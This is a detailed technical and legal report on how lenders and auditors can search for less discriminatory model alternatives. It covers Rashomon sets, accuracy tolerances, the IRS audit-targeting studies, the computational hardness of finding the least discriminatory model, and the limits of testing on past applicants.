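At every tolerance ε, a typical randomly sampled model had far more disparity than the fairest one. On German Credit with an ε of 2%, the best of 40 random models would have about 46% less disparity than the starting model. Direct optimisation removed all the disparity with less than a quarter of that tolerance. On Heritage Health, random sampling from all possible sets of decisions reduced disparity only a little, although sampling only linear models worked better.

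A random model changes decisions in both groups and in both directions, so many of the changes cancel out. At an ε of 2%, random models changed 12% of decisions on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on Heritage Health. The effects average out more completely in larger datasets. By a rough calculation from these shares, random models' disparities typically differ from their average by about 2 points on German Credit, but by less than 0.1 points on Heritage Health. Drawing more models barely helps because their disparities vary so little.

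The size of the Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much a developer can expect to reduce disparity. On German Credit, the set contains about 5 × 10⁶⁵ models at an ε of 0.5% and 6 × 10¹¹⁹ at 2%. In nearly all of them the flips are scattered at random, and only a tiny share have low disparity.

On average, the linear models used only about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit, 15% on Adult and 2% on Heritage Health, while random models used nearly all of it. Ordinary retraining thus stays close to the starting model. This protects accuracy but leaves most of the tolerance unused.

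### Could a developer build the fairest model?

Dai and colleagues search a set that includes models ordinary training may never produce, which they describe as a limitation in their January 2025 preprint. In the published version, they respond that a company can obtain the fairest model by training an accurate model and then setting a separate cut-off for each group, and that it could obtain the random models by adding chance to its decisions. Their response is convincing for the fairest model, which matters most here.

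Separate cut-offs require the lender to use each applicant's sex when deciding, which risks disparate treatment. In the example with 50 men and 50 women, a lender with a single cut-off could approve the three women with chances of 44%, 46% and 48% only by also approving every man in that range, which could cancel the gain. The figures from direct optimisation therefore show what is possible when the developer can use group membership, and a developer who cannot should expect smaller gains.

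Inaccurate probability estimates can also hide lost accuracy, because the method uses the same estimates to choose which decisions to flip and to calculate how much accuracy the flips lose. Suppose a model gives some rejected women a 48% chance of repaying when their true chance is 35%. Approving one of them appears to add 0.04 expected errors but actually adds 0.3. The lender would believe it had stayed within its tolerance while losing several times as much accuracy as it had calculated.

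The Rashomon set can depend heavily on the model used to estimate probabilities. When Dai and colleagues repeated their German Credit analysis using XGBoost's probabilities to define the set, none of their sampled logistic regressions qualified, even at an ε of 2%. Yet XGBoost had predicted only 69.4% of actual outcomes correctly, less than logistic regression and slightly less than giving everybody the same prediction. With only 1,000 records, German Credit is probably too small to support precise claims about half a percentage point of accuracy.

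A further check on Adult better supports the reduction in disparity. The researchers split the data into three parts and used one to estimate probabilities, one to choose the cut-offs and one to measure the result. Across six arrangements of the parts, the disparity in selection rates at each ε typically varied by less than 0.8 points. But they used actual outcomes only to estimate the probabilities, so the check did not test whether the real loss of accuracy was as small as calculated.

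Sharma and colleagues prove that estimates of the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity become exact as data accumulate, provided the probabilities are correct. The amount of data needed grows with the square of the correction to the cut-offs, so this limit is hardest to estimate when a developer wants a large reduction in disparity. Their guarantees do not cover probabilities from a trained model, but they tried such probabilities on the Adult dataset and compared the estimated limit with several methods that train fairer models or adjust existing ones. Those methods had higher error than the limit at comparable levels of disparity, so a developer using them should expect more error than the theoretical minimum. One other method fell below the limit, but it calculates a different lower bound.

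### How much depends on the tolerance

With the probabilities fixed, the tolerance ε determines how much of the disparity a developer can remove. In the example with many people near even odds, a developer can reduce the disparity by 4 points when ε is 0.1% and remove it completely when ε is 1.1%. On Adult, a developer with a tolerance of 1% would conclude that some disparity is unavoidable, while one with a tolerance of 2.5% would conclude that all of it can be avoided.

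No general rule sets ε, the allowed drop in accuracy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a drop of 1–3% as typical, while *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) says the choice depends on the application. Dai and colleagues suggest that companies may want to set ε as high as they can to have more models to choose from, but should then expect to lose the full amount. They consider the loss of slightly over 2% on the Adult dataset acceptable, based on what lenders have accepted in practice.

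Even accuracy losses this small can matter considerably. On Adult, losing two percentage points raises the error rate from 15.6% to 17.6%, about one-eighth more errors. On Heritage Health, the logistic regression is less than half a point more accurate than making the same prediction for everybody, so a tolerance of 1–3% would allow a useless model. Developers can guard against this mistake by comparing ε with the accuracy a model adds over that constant prediction.

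A higher tolerance also changes who is affected. With an ε of 0.1% on German Credit, random models almost never changed decisions on people with an estimated probability below 40% or above 60%. At 2%, they sometimes changed decisions on people with probabilities as low as 10% or as high as 90%. Direct optimisation avoids the most extreme cases while it can still change other decisions with less loss of accuracy, but it also reaches more certain cases as it removes more disparity.

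Because a lender will usually measure the loss from its own baseline, the quality of that baseline matters as much as the size of ε. If the baseline is one point below the best possible accuracy, an ε of 0.1% lets the lender choose a model up to 1.1 points below the best, which is enough to close the whole 20-point gap in the easier version of the example. If the baseline is already the best possible, the same ε leaves 16 points of the gap. The lender can measure its baseline's error rate, but it can only estimate how much of that error is noise.

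## Can a developer know in advance which changes will reduce disparity?

A developer who cannot set separate cut-offs for men and women has no direct way to choose who gets a different decision. They can only build the model differently, for example by predicting another outcome or using other data, and then check how each group's selection rate changed. Black and colleagues write that nobody can tell beforehand which of these interventions will reduce disparity most.

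### Model building as a tree

Black and colleagues compare model building to a tree. The developer decides what the model should predict, what data to collect, how to prepare the data, which features to use, what type of model to train and how to test the result. Every option is a branch that leads to further choices, and the finished models are the leaves.

A developer who tries only one option at each step never sees the models that the other options would have produced, and the earliest choices leave the most models unseen. If a lender defines default as 12 weeks of missed payments, for example, it will not find any of the models it could have trained to predict 16 or 20 weeks of missed payments, no matter how many features and model types it then tries.

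Each decision a developer makes multiplies the number of possible models. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) lists nine ordinary decisions with two to five options each, which give 61,440 combinations. A developer who fixes only the model type, the cut-off and the way of dividing the data for testing has ruled out all but 1,280 of them.

Developers cannot easily predict how a change will affect disparity because they do not control where the model's line between approval and rejection falls. That line depends on details of the training data. Suppose women have shorter credit histories than men, and a lender drops credit history from the model to help them. The retrained model gives more weight to the remaining features, such as income. If women are further behind men on income than on credit history, their approval rate may fall.

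FinRegLab, a US research organisation that studies financial technology, had researchers use proprietary and open-source tools to identify the features driving a credit model's disparity. Its *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* reports that dropping those features did not produce less discriminatory models. This is likely because the remaining features carried much of the same information.

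### Changing the prediction target

The best-documented change of target comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which uses models to help choose whom to audit. Because an audit is a burden, the group selected at a higher rate is worse off. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used about 72,000 audits from 2010–14. The IRS had picked these taxpayers at random, so the data include audit results even for people whom a model would not have flagged.

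Some models predicted whether a person had underpaid by more than $200, and others predicted by how much. Each model then selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, matching the average audit rate in those years. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method similar to the one the IRS has historically used, while random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees.

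| Model | Target | Yearly revenue | Audits finding little or nothing | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Gradient boosting | Whether | $4.05bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Gradient boosting | How much | $10.20bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn |

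The random forest that predicted whether people had underpaid their taxes selected mostly lower-middle and middle earners for audit, and nobody in the top fifth of incomes. When the researchers changed the target to the amount underpaid, the audit rate rose almost steadily with income, much as it would if the IRS knew exactly how much each person had underpaid.

Whether the second random forest performs as well as the first depends on the measure. It brought in more than three times the revenue, but nearly a quarter of its audits found little or nothing, and its audits cost six times as much. A developer who judged both models on how often they correctly flagged an underpayment would prefer the first. To compare models with different targets, a developer needs a measure independent of the target, such as revenue minus costs, which was $9.72 billion for the second model and $2.97 billion for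 the first.

Income is not a protected characteristic, but a related study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), looked at race. It estimated taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods, because the IRS does not record it. It focused on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-income workers. Its two simulated targets were the dollar amount of wrongly claimed credits alone, which the IRS prioritises, and the dollar amount of all underpaid tax.

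| How claimants come to be audited | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | 1.96 points |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 1.75 points |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 points |

The new target reversed the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues explain that the claimants who underpaid most tended to have business income and were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which led to larger corrections to their credits.

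The developer could have predicted the direction of this change. When the researchers selected people by true amounts instead of predictions, Black claimants still had the higher audit rate when selection was based on overclaimed credits (2.31% against 1.23%) and the lower rate when it was based on total underpaid tax (0.74% against 1.63%). That comparison requires only past outcomes and an estimate of each person's group. A lender could likewise compare the groups' default rates under several definitions of default before training any model.

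### Changing the data or the training

Lenders see repayment only from the applicants they funded. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) studied ways to fill in the missing outcomes for rejected applicants. They used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and simulated the funding decisions and defaults so that they had an outcome for everyone. They measured disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants.

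The researchers estimated outcomes for the unfunded applicants, added them to the training data, and searched for the model with the least disparity. The resulting models had less disparity than the benchmark models and predicted about equally well. They also predicted better than every model trained only on funded applicants, and only one of those models had lower disparity. Tests on funded applicants alone understated disparity for all the methods, so a lender that checks only its existing borrowers could misjudge whether an intervention has worked.

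New kinds of data can also make a model more accurate. FinRegLab (2025) reports that machine learning and data on applicants' cash flow significantly improved predictions and expanded access to credit without raising lenders' default risk. But wider access does not necessarily reduce disparity. If approval rates rise by five percentage points for both men and women, the gap stays the same.

FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that automated methods, including some that build a fairness goal into training, gave lenders a choice of models with larger gains in fairness and smaller losses of accuracy than other approaches did. A developer using these methods does not need to guess which feature to remove, because the algorithm tries many adjustments and measures the effect of each.

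A developer can do something similar when choosing a model's hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. Developers already try many settings and compare their accuracy, and Black and colleagues suggest also measuring disparity and choosing the equally accurate setting with the least. They cite research in which tuning for fairness produced models with very similar performance and less disparity, even when the rest of the process was optimized only for accuracy.

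### An experiment with 61,440 models

Simson and colleagues trained a model for every combination of their nine decisions, an approach called multiverse analysis. The models used census data to predict whether low-income Americans had public health insurance. The fairness measure was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates. It runs from 0, when the groups have equal rates, to 1. With more than two groups, they used the largest gap between any pair.

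The results spanned the full range from 0 to 1, and fairness was only weakly related to accuracy (a correlation of 0.19). The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in fairness each decision explained, alone or combined with others.

| Decision | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| How to divide the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| Division of the data combined with the cut-off | 31.3% |
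| Cut-off | 8.1% |
| Any other decision or combination | 0.8% or less |

The most important decision was how to divide the data. Few developers would have guessed this, and it surprised the researchers too. Decisions that might seem more relevant to fairness, such as whether the model could use race or sex, mattered little on their own, as did the type of model and the way of preparing age and income.

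The second row of the table shows a strong interaction between how the data was divided and which cut-off was used. When the training and test sets had the same share of people with public insurance, a cut-off that separated off 10% of people produced the least fair models, but with any other division it produced the fairest models on average. A developer who tested one change at a time would need only 23 models besides the baseline, but might conclude that this cut-off was the best choice or the worst, depending on how the baseline divided the data.

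These results probably overstate how much a lender could gain. Accuracy fell into three clusters that largely matched the three cut-offs, so many of the models were not equally accurate. A few errors in a very small group can also produce a very large gap on the fairness measure, and the smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the training data.

The experiment also suggests that a small sample of models is enough to identify the decisions that matter most. Estimates of importance from a random 1% of the models, about 614, correlated almost perfectly (0.996) with those from the full set, though the sample was much less reliable for ranking the minor decisions. A developer could therefore run a pilot on their own data to find the few most important decisions, then focus the rest of the search on those.

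### Does a successful intervention work elsewhere?

Simson and colleagues used a single dataset, so their ranking of decisions may not hold for a lender's data. Other evidence is indirect, but it suggests that developers should not count on an intervention that works on one dataset to work on another. For example, retraining on resampled data or with new random seeds reduced disparity on Adult but had no significant effect on German Credit.

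One popular training method repeatedly reweights the training data until the model meets a fairness requirement. Coston and colleagues used an adapted version to reduce disparity in their lending experiment. Black, Elzayn and colleagues applied the original version to the random forest that predicted whether people had underpaid their taxes. Requiring equal audit rates across income groups cut revenue from $3.05 billion to $2.75 billion, and requiring equal true positive rates cut it to $0.69 billion.

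The audit rates were still unequal. The method equalised predictions across all taxpayers, but the IRS can audit only the few at the top of the list, where the groups could still differ. An employer that uses a model to fill a few vacancies could have the same problem. A simpler rule, under which the audit rate could never fall as income rose, reduced revenue only to $3.00 billion.

In the tax models, the effect of one choice also depended on another. When the models predicted whether people had underpaid, the linear one produced audit rates that rose roughly with income, while the more flexible ones concentrated audits on middle-income people. When the models predicted how much people had underpaid, the flexible ones came close to the ideal pattern. A developer who tested flexible models only with the first target would wrongly conclude that flexibility was the problem.

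The budget also mattered, because an audit of someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. If the IRS had only $125 million a year and worked down each random forest's list until the money ran out, it would raise $2.2 billion using the forest that predicts how much people underpaid and $3.7 billion using the one that predicts whether they underpaid. If the IRS instead chose the audits with the highest predicted return per dollar spent, every model would select almost only lower earners.

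### Are the published successes a fair sample?

Black and colleagues cite two partial searches as successes. One is Coston and colleagues' study of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS uses up to 137 features. Coston and colleagues examined simple models that used only age and number of prior offences, and kept those with an average prediction error within 1% of COMPAS's. The table compares the average risk scores of Black and white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

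| Defendants compared | Gap under COMPAS | Smallest value among comparable models | Largest value among comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.194 | −0.060 | 0.120 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.156 | 0.049 | 0.125 |
| Those who did not | 0.174 | 0.044 | 0.117 |

Coston and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm designed to find the smallest and largest gaps, not a random search as Black and colleagues describe. They measured predicted risk rather than selection rates, and the algorithm used defendants' race during training. The study is good evidence that a developer can find a fairer model by optimising at one stage, but it provides little evidence about the chances of finding one by trying a few changes without knowing which will help.

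COMPAS was also an easy baseline to improve on, because every comparable model had a smaller gap. A developer whose baseline is already a simple, carefully chosen model should expect a smaller reduction. None of the comparable models eliminated the gap among defendants who reoffended or among those who did not.

The best-known successes do not come from a random sample of models. COMPAS was already notorious for its racial disparities when Coston and colleagues studied it, and Upstart agreed to independent monitoring after civil rights groups raised concerns about its lending model. Models that attract such attention probably have more disparity to remove than most. Researchers who propose a new method also have an incentive to publish cases where it works.

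The failed attempts, which are easier to overlook, include dropping the features that drive disparity, retraining on German Credit and imposing fairness requirements on the tax models. Partial searches can work, especially when nobody has checked the baseline for disparity, but the published cases aren't enough to tell how often they fail.

### When a change helps one group and hurts another

The examples so far mostly compare two groups, but a lender has to consider several. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other characteristics. Black and colleagues warn that a model may narrow the gap between Black and white applicants while widening the gap between Hispanic and white applicants, or reduce racial disparity while increasing disparity between men and women.

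| | White | Black | Hispanic | Black–white gap | Hispanic–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 45% | 50% | 15 points | 10 points |
| Alternative | 57% | 52% | 44% | 5 points | 13 points |

In this invented example, the alternative removes two-thirds of one gap and makes the other worse. Whether it counts as less discriminatory depends on how the lender weighs the two gaps.

Each additional comparison makes a suitable model harder to find. Suppose a lender tracks five gaps, and a random change is as likely to narrow each one as to widen it. If the gaps moved independently, only one change in 32 would narrow all five. Real gaps often move together, and a lender may accept a small increase in one of them, so the odds are usually better. Black and colleagues agree that extra requirements reduce the number of less discriminatory models a developer can find, but they do not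 expect these requirements to rule out all such models.

Checking race and sex separately can also miss a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for a loan. The lender approves 60% of Black men and white women, but only 40% of Black women and white men. The approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but it is 20 percentage points lower for Black women than for Black men.

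Combining groups can hide disparities in the same way. Simson and colleagues found that comparing the largest racial group with everyone else often concealed gaps between smaller groups. They scored each model's fairness in 28 ways, varying how they combined groups, which groups they left out and which part of the population they tested on. For 94.5% of the models, the score changed by at least 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the predictions stayed the same. A developer should therefore choose the groups and the test population before comparing interventions.

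### Protected characteristics in training and testing

A developer needs to know or estimate applicants' race or sex to measure disparity. The legal risk depends on how the developer uses this information.

- **In testing:** the developer trains models without the information and uses it only to compare their selection rates. Black and colleagues argue that this should not count as disparate treatment.
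- **In training:** the algorithm uses the information to reduce disparity, but the finished model does not need it to score an applicant. Legal scholars disagree about when this is lawful, and FinRegLab (2023) lists it among the questions for public policy.
- **In decisions:** the lender treats applicants differently according to their group, for example by setting separate cut-offs. This carries the greatest risk of disparate treatment.

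An algorithm that reduces disparity during training can find a good model without the developer knowing which change will help. But it usually needs data on protected characteristics, and using that data in training is less clearly legal than using it only in testing. A developer who uses it only in testing has to rely more on trial and error.

The distinction between training and testing is not sharp in practice. Suppose a developer trains 500 models without using race and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap. The developer has still used race to choose the final model. If the developer automates this process and uses each result to choose the next settings, it becomes very similar to training with a fairness goal.

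Two Supreme Court decisions explain much of the caution. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost everyone who would have been promoted was white. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the people who had done well. In 2023, the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

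Black and colleagues argue that neither decision prevents a company from comparing models before using one. In New Haven, candidates had already taken the exam and had a legitimate expectation that the results would count. Nobody has a similar claim to be judged by a particular one of many equally accurate models. The admissions case concerned decisions about individual applicants that turned on their race, whereas a developer compares models using past data. Black and colleagues accept that racial quotas are unlawful and that the legality of some newer techniques is uncertain.

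The 2024 argument is persuasive for testing and weaker for training. It relies partly on the idea that civil rights law encourages companies to look for disparate impact in their own practices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule against disparate impact liability weakens that support for lending outside housing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits disparate treatment, so a lender that uses race or sex in training may now risk a disparate treatment claim without reducing its risk of a disparate impact claim.

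## How hard is it to compute the least discriminatory model?

A developer who tries changes one at a time may find a less discriminatory model, but cannot tell how much better the best one would be. In a more systematic search, it is easiest to find some model that improves on the baseline. Getting close to the least discriminatory model is harder, and proving that no better model exists is hardest, because the proof has to rule out every alternative. A lender needs that proof to show that its disparity is unavoidable, but a plaintiff needs only one better model to win a disparate impact case.

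### Deciding whether a better model exists

Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether an LDA exists is NP-complete, even for a lender that knows everything about the population. In their version of the problem, applicants are divided into types, each with its own set of features. The lender knows how many people of each type are in each group and what share of them would repay. A model approves or rejects each type as a whole. The lender wants to know whether any model has at least the baseline's utility and strictly less disparity, whichever group the disparity favors.

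A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. The hardest problems in this class are called NP-complete. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes one of them, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, and there are tens of thousands. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

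A lender can easily check a proposed LDA by adding up its utility and disparity. Finding one by trying every possible model quickly becomes impossible as the number of types grows, since 10 types allow 1,024 models and 100 types allow more than 10³⁰.

### Turning a number puzzle into a lending problem

The proof uses Subset Sum, an NP-complete problem. Given a list of positive and negative whole numbers, the task is to find some that add up to zero. For the list 5, 4, −3, −9, the answer is 5 + 4 − 9. Laufer and colleagues show how to turn any such list into a population of applicants, so that a fast method for finding LDAs would also solve Subset Sum.

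Each positive number becomes a type with twice that many men, and each negative number becomes a type with twice its absolute value in women. Everyone in these types would repay. Two extra types, E and F below, complete the population and make the number of men and women equal. With 50 of each, approving one more person changes the disparity by 2 percentage points.

| Type | Number in the list | People | Would they repay? | Effect of approval on disparity |
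|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 men | Yes | +20 points |
| B | 4 | 8 men | Yes | +16 points |
| C | −3 | 6 women | Yes | −12 points |
| D | −9 | 18 women | Yes | −36 points |
| E | None | 1 man | Yes | +2 points |
| F | None | 31 men, 26 women | No | +10 points |

The baseline approves only type E, so it makes one good loan and has a disparity of 2 points. Suppose each bad loan cancels out one good loan. An LDA then has very few options:

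- It cannot approve type F, because 57 bad loans would outweigh all 43 good ones.
- It cannot approve type E. The effects of types A to D are all multiples of 4 points, so adding 2 always leaves a disparity of at least 2 points in one direction or the other.
- It must approve somebody, or its utility would be below the baseline's.

The LDA must therefore approve some of types A to D, and the effects of the approved types must add up to zero. Approving A, B and D does this, with 18 men and 18 women (5 + 4 − 9 = 0). If the last number in the list were −10, no combination would add up to zero and the baseline would have no LDA.

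### Why the limit is weak

In the populations built for this proof, the baseline's whole disparity comes from approving one person, and it is hard to determine whether the lender can remove that small disparity. Laufer and colleagues argue that this difficulty mostly disappears if an LDA must improve on the baseline by some minimum amount. If a lender's model is within one percentage point of the lowest possible disparity, a plaintiff who must beat it by more than a point cannot do so.

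Getting that close is much easier than finding the exact minimum. Suppose there are 100 types, and the lender rounds each type's effect on disparity to the nearest 0.01 points. It then makes a table of the highest-utility combination of types for each possible rounded total, from −100 to +100 points. The table has about 20,000 entries, and the lender updates it once per type, which takes about two million steps. Rounding puts the result at most one point above the true minimum. Finer rounding gets closer but takes proportionately longer.

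Laufer and colleagues omit the proof of their own approximation result, and there is a problem with how they state it in their appendix. They define success there as a proportional reduction, such as cutting the baseline's disparity by at least a tenth, and give a running time proportional to *n*³. In the example above, any model that cuts the 2-point disparity by at least a tenth must cut it to zero, so finding one again means solving Subset Sum. Unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, the claim can hold only if *n* counts people rather than types. They avoid this problem in the main text by using a minimum improvement in percentage points.

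If *n* counts people, even an exact search is manageable for a lender of moderate size. With 500 men and 500 women, a table of every possible combination of how many men and how many women are approved has 251,001 entries. Updating it for each of 1,000 types takes about 250 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds. The theorem's hard cases involve populations so large that the table would be unmanageable, even though their size can be written in a few digits.

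Laufer and colleagues also tested exact and approximate algorithms on 250 simulated populations, 164 of which had an LDA. The exact algorithm's worst running times rose very steeply as they used more digits to describe the populations, while the approximate algorithms stayed fast and usually found an LDA when there was one. Each population had only four or five types, and so at most 32 possible models, so the test illustrates the theory but is weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform on a realistic lending problem.

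The larger obstacle is that real lenders do not have full information. With 20 yes-or-no features there are over a million types of applicant, and a lender may never have lent to anyone of most types. It must estimate their chances of repaying from other borrowers, using a model that cannot produce every combination of approvals and rejections. Laufer and colleagues stress that their result does not show that a firm can efficiently learn a nearly least discriminatory model by ordinary training on samples, although they cite other research that does show this for several kinds of model. Lacking full information cannot make the problem easier, and it may stop an otherwise fast method from working at all.

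### Why deciding person by person is easier

The theorem seems to conflict with the knapsack method of Dai and colleagues, which quickly finds the fairest set of decisions within a given tolerance. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of applicants, because most of the work is sorting them.

The difference is that Dai and colleagues let the lender decide about each person separately. In the example above, such a lender could approve the man of type E and a single woman of type C, which removes the disparity and adds a good loan. Changing the decision for one person has the same effect on disparity for anyone in the same group, but types differ in size, so a lender that must approve whole types has to find a combination that cancels the disparity exactly. Even so, Dai and colleagues guarantee a result only to within roughly one person's effect on the disparity, and the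 theorem's cases are hard because of that margin.

Lotteries would also make the problem easy, because a lender could approve a random share of the applicants of a given type. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object that a rejected applicant could reapply until approved.

### Searching every linear model

Most lenders need a formula that they can apply to any applicant. Gillis and colleagues search all linear models, which approve applicants whose weighted features add up to a high enough total. They look for the weights that give the least disparity, subject to two limits:

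- false negative rate ≤ baseline's false negative rate + slack
- false positive rate ≤ baseline's false positive rate + slack.

The false negative rate is the share of good borrowers that the model rejects. The slack is zero by default. Limiting both rates, rather than total errors, prevents the new model from making more bad loans in exchange for rejecting fewer good borrowers.

The problem is a mixed-integer programme, meaning that some of its unknowns, here the model's weights, can vary continuously, while others must be whole numbers. The whole-number unknowns include a variable for each applicant that equals 1 if the model gets that person wrong and 0 otherwise. Ordinary fair training methods replace these counts of mistakes with smoother quantities that are easier to minimise. If such a method fails to find an LDA, the developer cannot tell whether none exists or whether the method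 missed it because of the substitution.

A solver for these programmes divides the possibilities into branches, for example according to whether the model classifies a particular applicant correctly. It calculates how low the disparity could go in each branch, and discards the branch if that is no lower than the disparity of the best model found so far. At any time it can report this best model and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model that meets the limits. If the best model has a disparity of 5 points and the bound is 3, the lender knows that another such model could reduce the disparity by at most 2 points. When the bound equals the best model's disparity, the solver has proved that no linear model within the limits has a lower disparity on that data.

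Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two kinds of baseline and three lending scenarios. The datasets were German Credit, Adult and data on home equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO. In the FICO data, they compared people with short credit files to everyone else, because short files are a common proxy for protected characteristics. They measured disparity as the gap between two groups' false negative rates, though their method can also minimise the gap in selection rates. The table shows the false negative gap before and after the search when the baseline was a logistic regression.

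| Dataset | Normal lending | Stricter approval | New market with fewer good borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 9.7 → 0 points | 13.9 → 9.5 points |
| German Credit | 12.3 → 0 points | 15.0 → 0 points | 12.3 → 4.0 points |
| Adult | 0.9 → 0 points | 2.5 → 0 points | 0.9 → 0.8 points |

The solver found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits. In 14 of them, it proved within an hour, and often within minutes, that it had found the best one. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. However, these audits were fairly small, and the solver searched data on 200 to about 6,500 people. In the FICO audit under normal lending, the solver ran out of time before it could prove that 3.3 points was the minimum, but a plaintiff would already have had a much better model to show a court.

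Three of the German Credit audits used a random forest as the baseline. In those audits, linear models could reduce the gap only by approving slightly more bad borrowers than the forest did. Gillis and colleagues consider this enough to refute the existence of an LDA, but caution that the refutation covers only linear models with the given features and data. A lender could not use it to rule out a less discriminatory random forest.

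Even a proven optimum applies only to the people in the audit data. The gap also shrank on separate test data in 15 of the 18 audits, but most of the new models exceeded at least one of the baseline's error rates there. In the FICO audit under normal lending, the new model approved 12.6% of bad borrowers in the test data and the baseline approved 11.6%, so the new model no longer met the condition for an acceptable alternative.

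### Estimating the trade-off from small models

Solvers of this kind do not scale to large neural networks, and a plaintiff may not be able to afford to train even one such network. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose training small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. Their main example is a hiring tool that scores written applications and video interviews. If the estimate shows that a model the same size as the defendant's could perform as well with a much smaller gap between groups, the plaintiff has evidence that a less discriminatory alternative exists without building one.

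They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, and disparity by the gap between two groups' average scores. They derive an upper bound on the lowest loss possible at each gap. Leaving out a remainder term, it has the form

lowest loss = C₁ + C₂/*P*^C₃ + C₂/*D*^C₄ + *S*(gap),

where *P* is the number of parameters in the model (the values it learns in training) and *D* is the number of training records. *S* is the extra loss that depends on the gap. Writing *a* = C₇ − gap for the disadvantaged group's average score, their expression simplifies to

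*S* = C₅ × {C₆ × [−log(1 − *a*) + *a*/(2(1 − *a*))] + (1 − C₆) × [−log *a* + (1 − *a*)/(2*a*)]}.

In the derivation, C₅ is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, C₆ is the share of that group without the predicted outcome, and C₇ is the other group's average score. Since *S* does not depend on *P* or *D*, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. Researchers can therefore use small models to find the shape of the curve for a large one.

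An auditor would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data the developer used. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train small models with different penalties on the gap, and record each model's loss and gap on the test data.
2. Draw a curve along the lowest losses at each gap.
3. Fit the seven constants, which takes at least seven models and preferably many more.
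4. Put the contested model's size and amount of training data into the formula, and compare its loss and gap with the resulting curve.

The derivation assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other features and changes everyone's odds of a good outcome by the same factor. It also assumes that the best models of a given size fall short of the ideal by the same amount for both groups and at every gap between them. The first assumption is unrealistic for lending, where groups often differ in income and credit history. The rule for how loss falls with model size and data comes from research on large language models and may not hold for other kinds of model.

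Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data, with 10,000 people and 20 features. They trained 1,200 networks in four sizes, from 8,080 to 423,040 parameters. Two of the features determined each person's group, which violated their first assumption, but the formula still matched the shape of the observed curves. Those two features also made it possible for the networks to infer each person's group, which is harder with most real data.

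They describe the match as close but imperfect and give no numerical measure of error. Many sets of constants fitted about equally well. In one version, they fitted the curve to the smallest networks and extrapolated it to the larger ones. They deliberately placed it below the larger networks' results because they had not trained those networks as well as they could have. An auditor who did the same might conclude that the developer had alternatives that nobody could build.

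The researchers also never varied the amount of data, so their results do not justify extrapolating to a larger dataset. For one of their synthetic populations, they published two sets of constants, with C₂ equal to 55 in one and 150 in the other. With a million training records, the largest network and a 10-point gap, these constants predict losses of about −0.1 and −1.0, but cross-entropy loss cannot be negative. An auditor would have to train models on datasets of several sizes before using the formula for a developer with far more data. Cen and colleagues suggest that if a court does not accept such an estimate as proof of an LDA, the estimate could still support a plaintiff's request for access to the model and its training data.

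## Will a measured reduction hold for new applicants?

A lender or a plaintiff wants to know how a model will treat future applicants, but can test it only on people who have already applied. Laufer and colleagues prove that test results alone are not enough to determine this. If no two applicants are identical, there is always a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has zero disparity on another.

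Suppose a lender has a file showing which past borrowers repaid and which defaulted, and a list of people who have applied since it began using its model. A rule could approve everyone in the file who repaid, reject everyone in the file who defaulted, and approve everyone on the list. It would make no errors on the file and would approve men and women on the list at the same rate.

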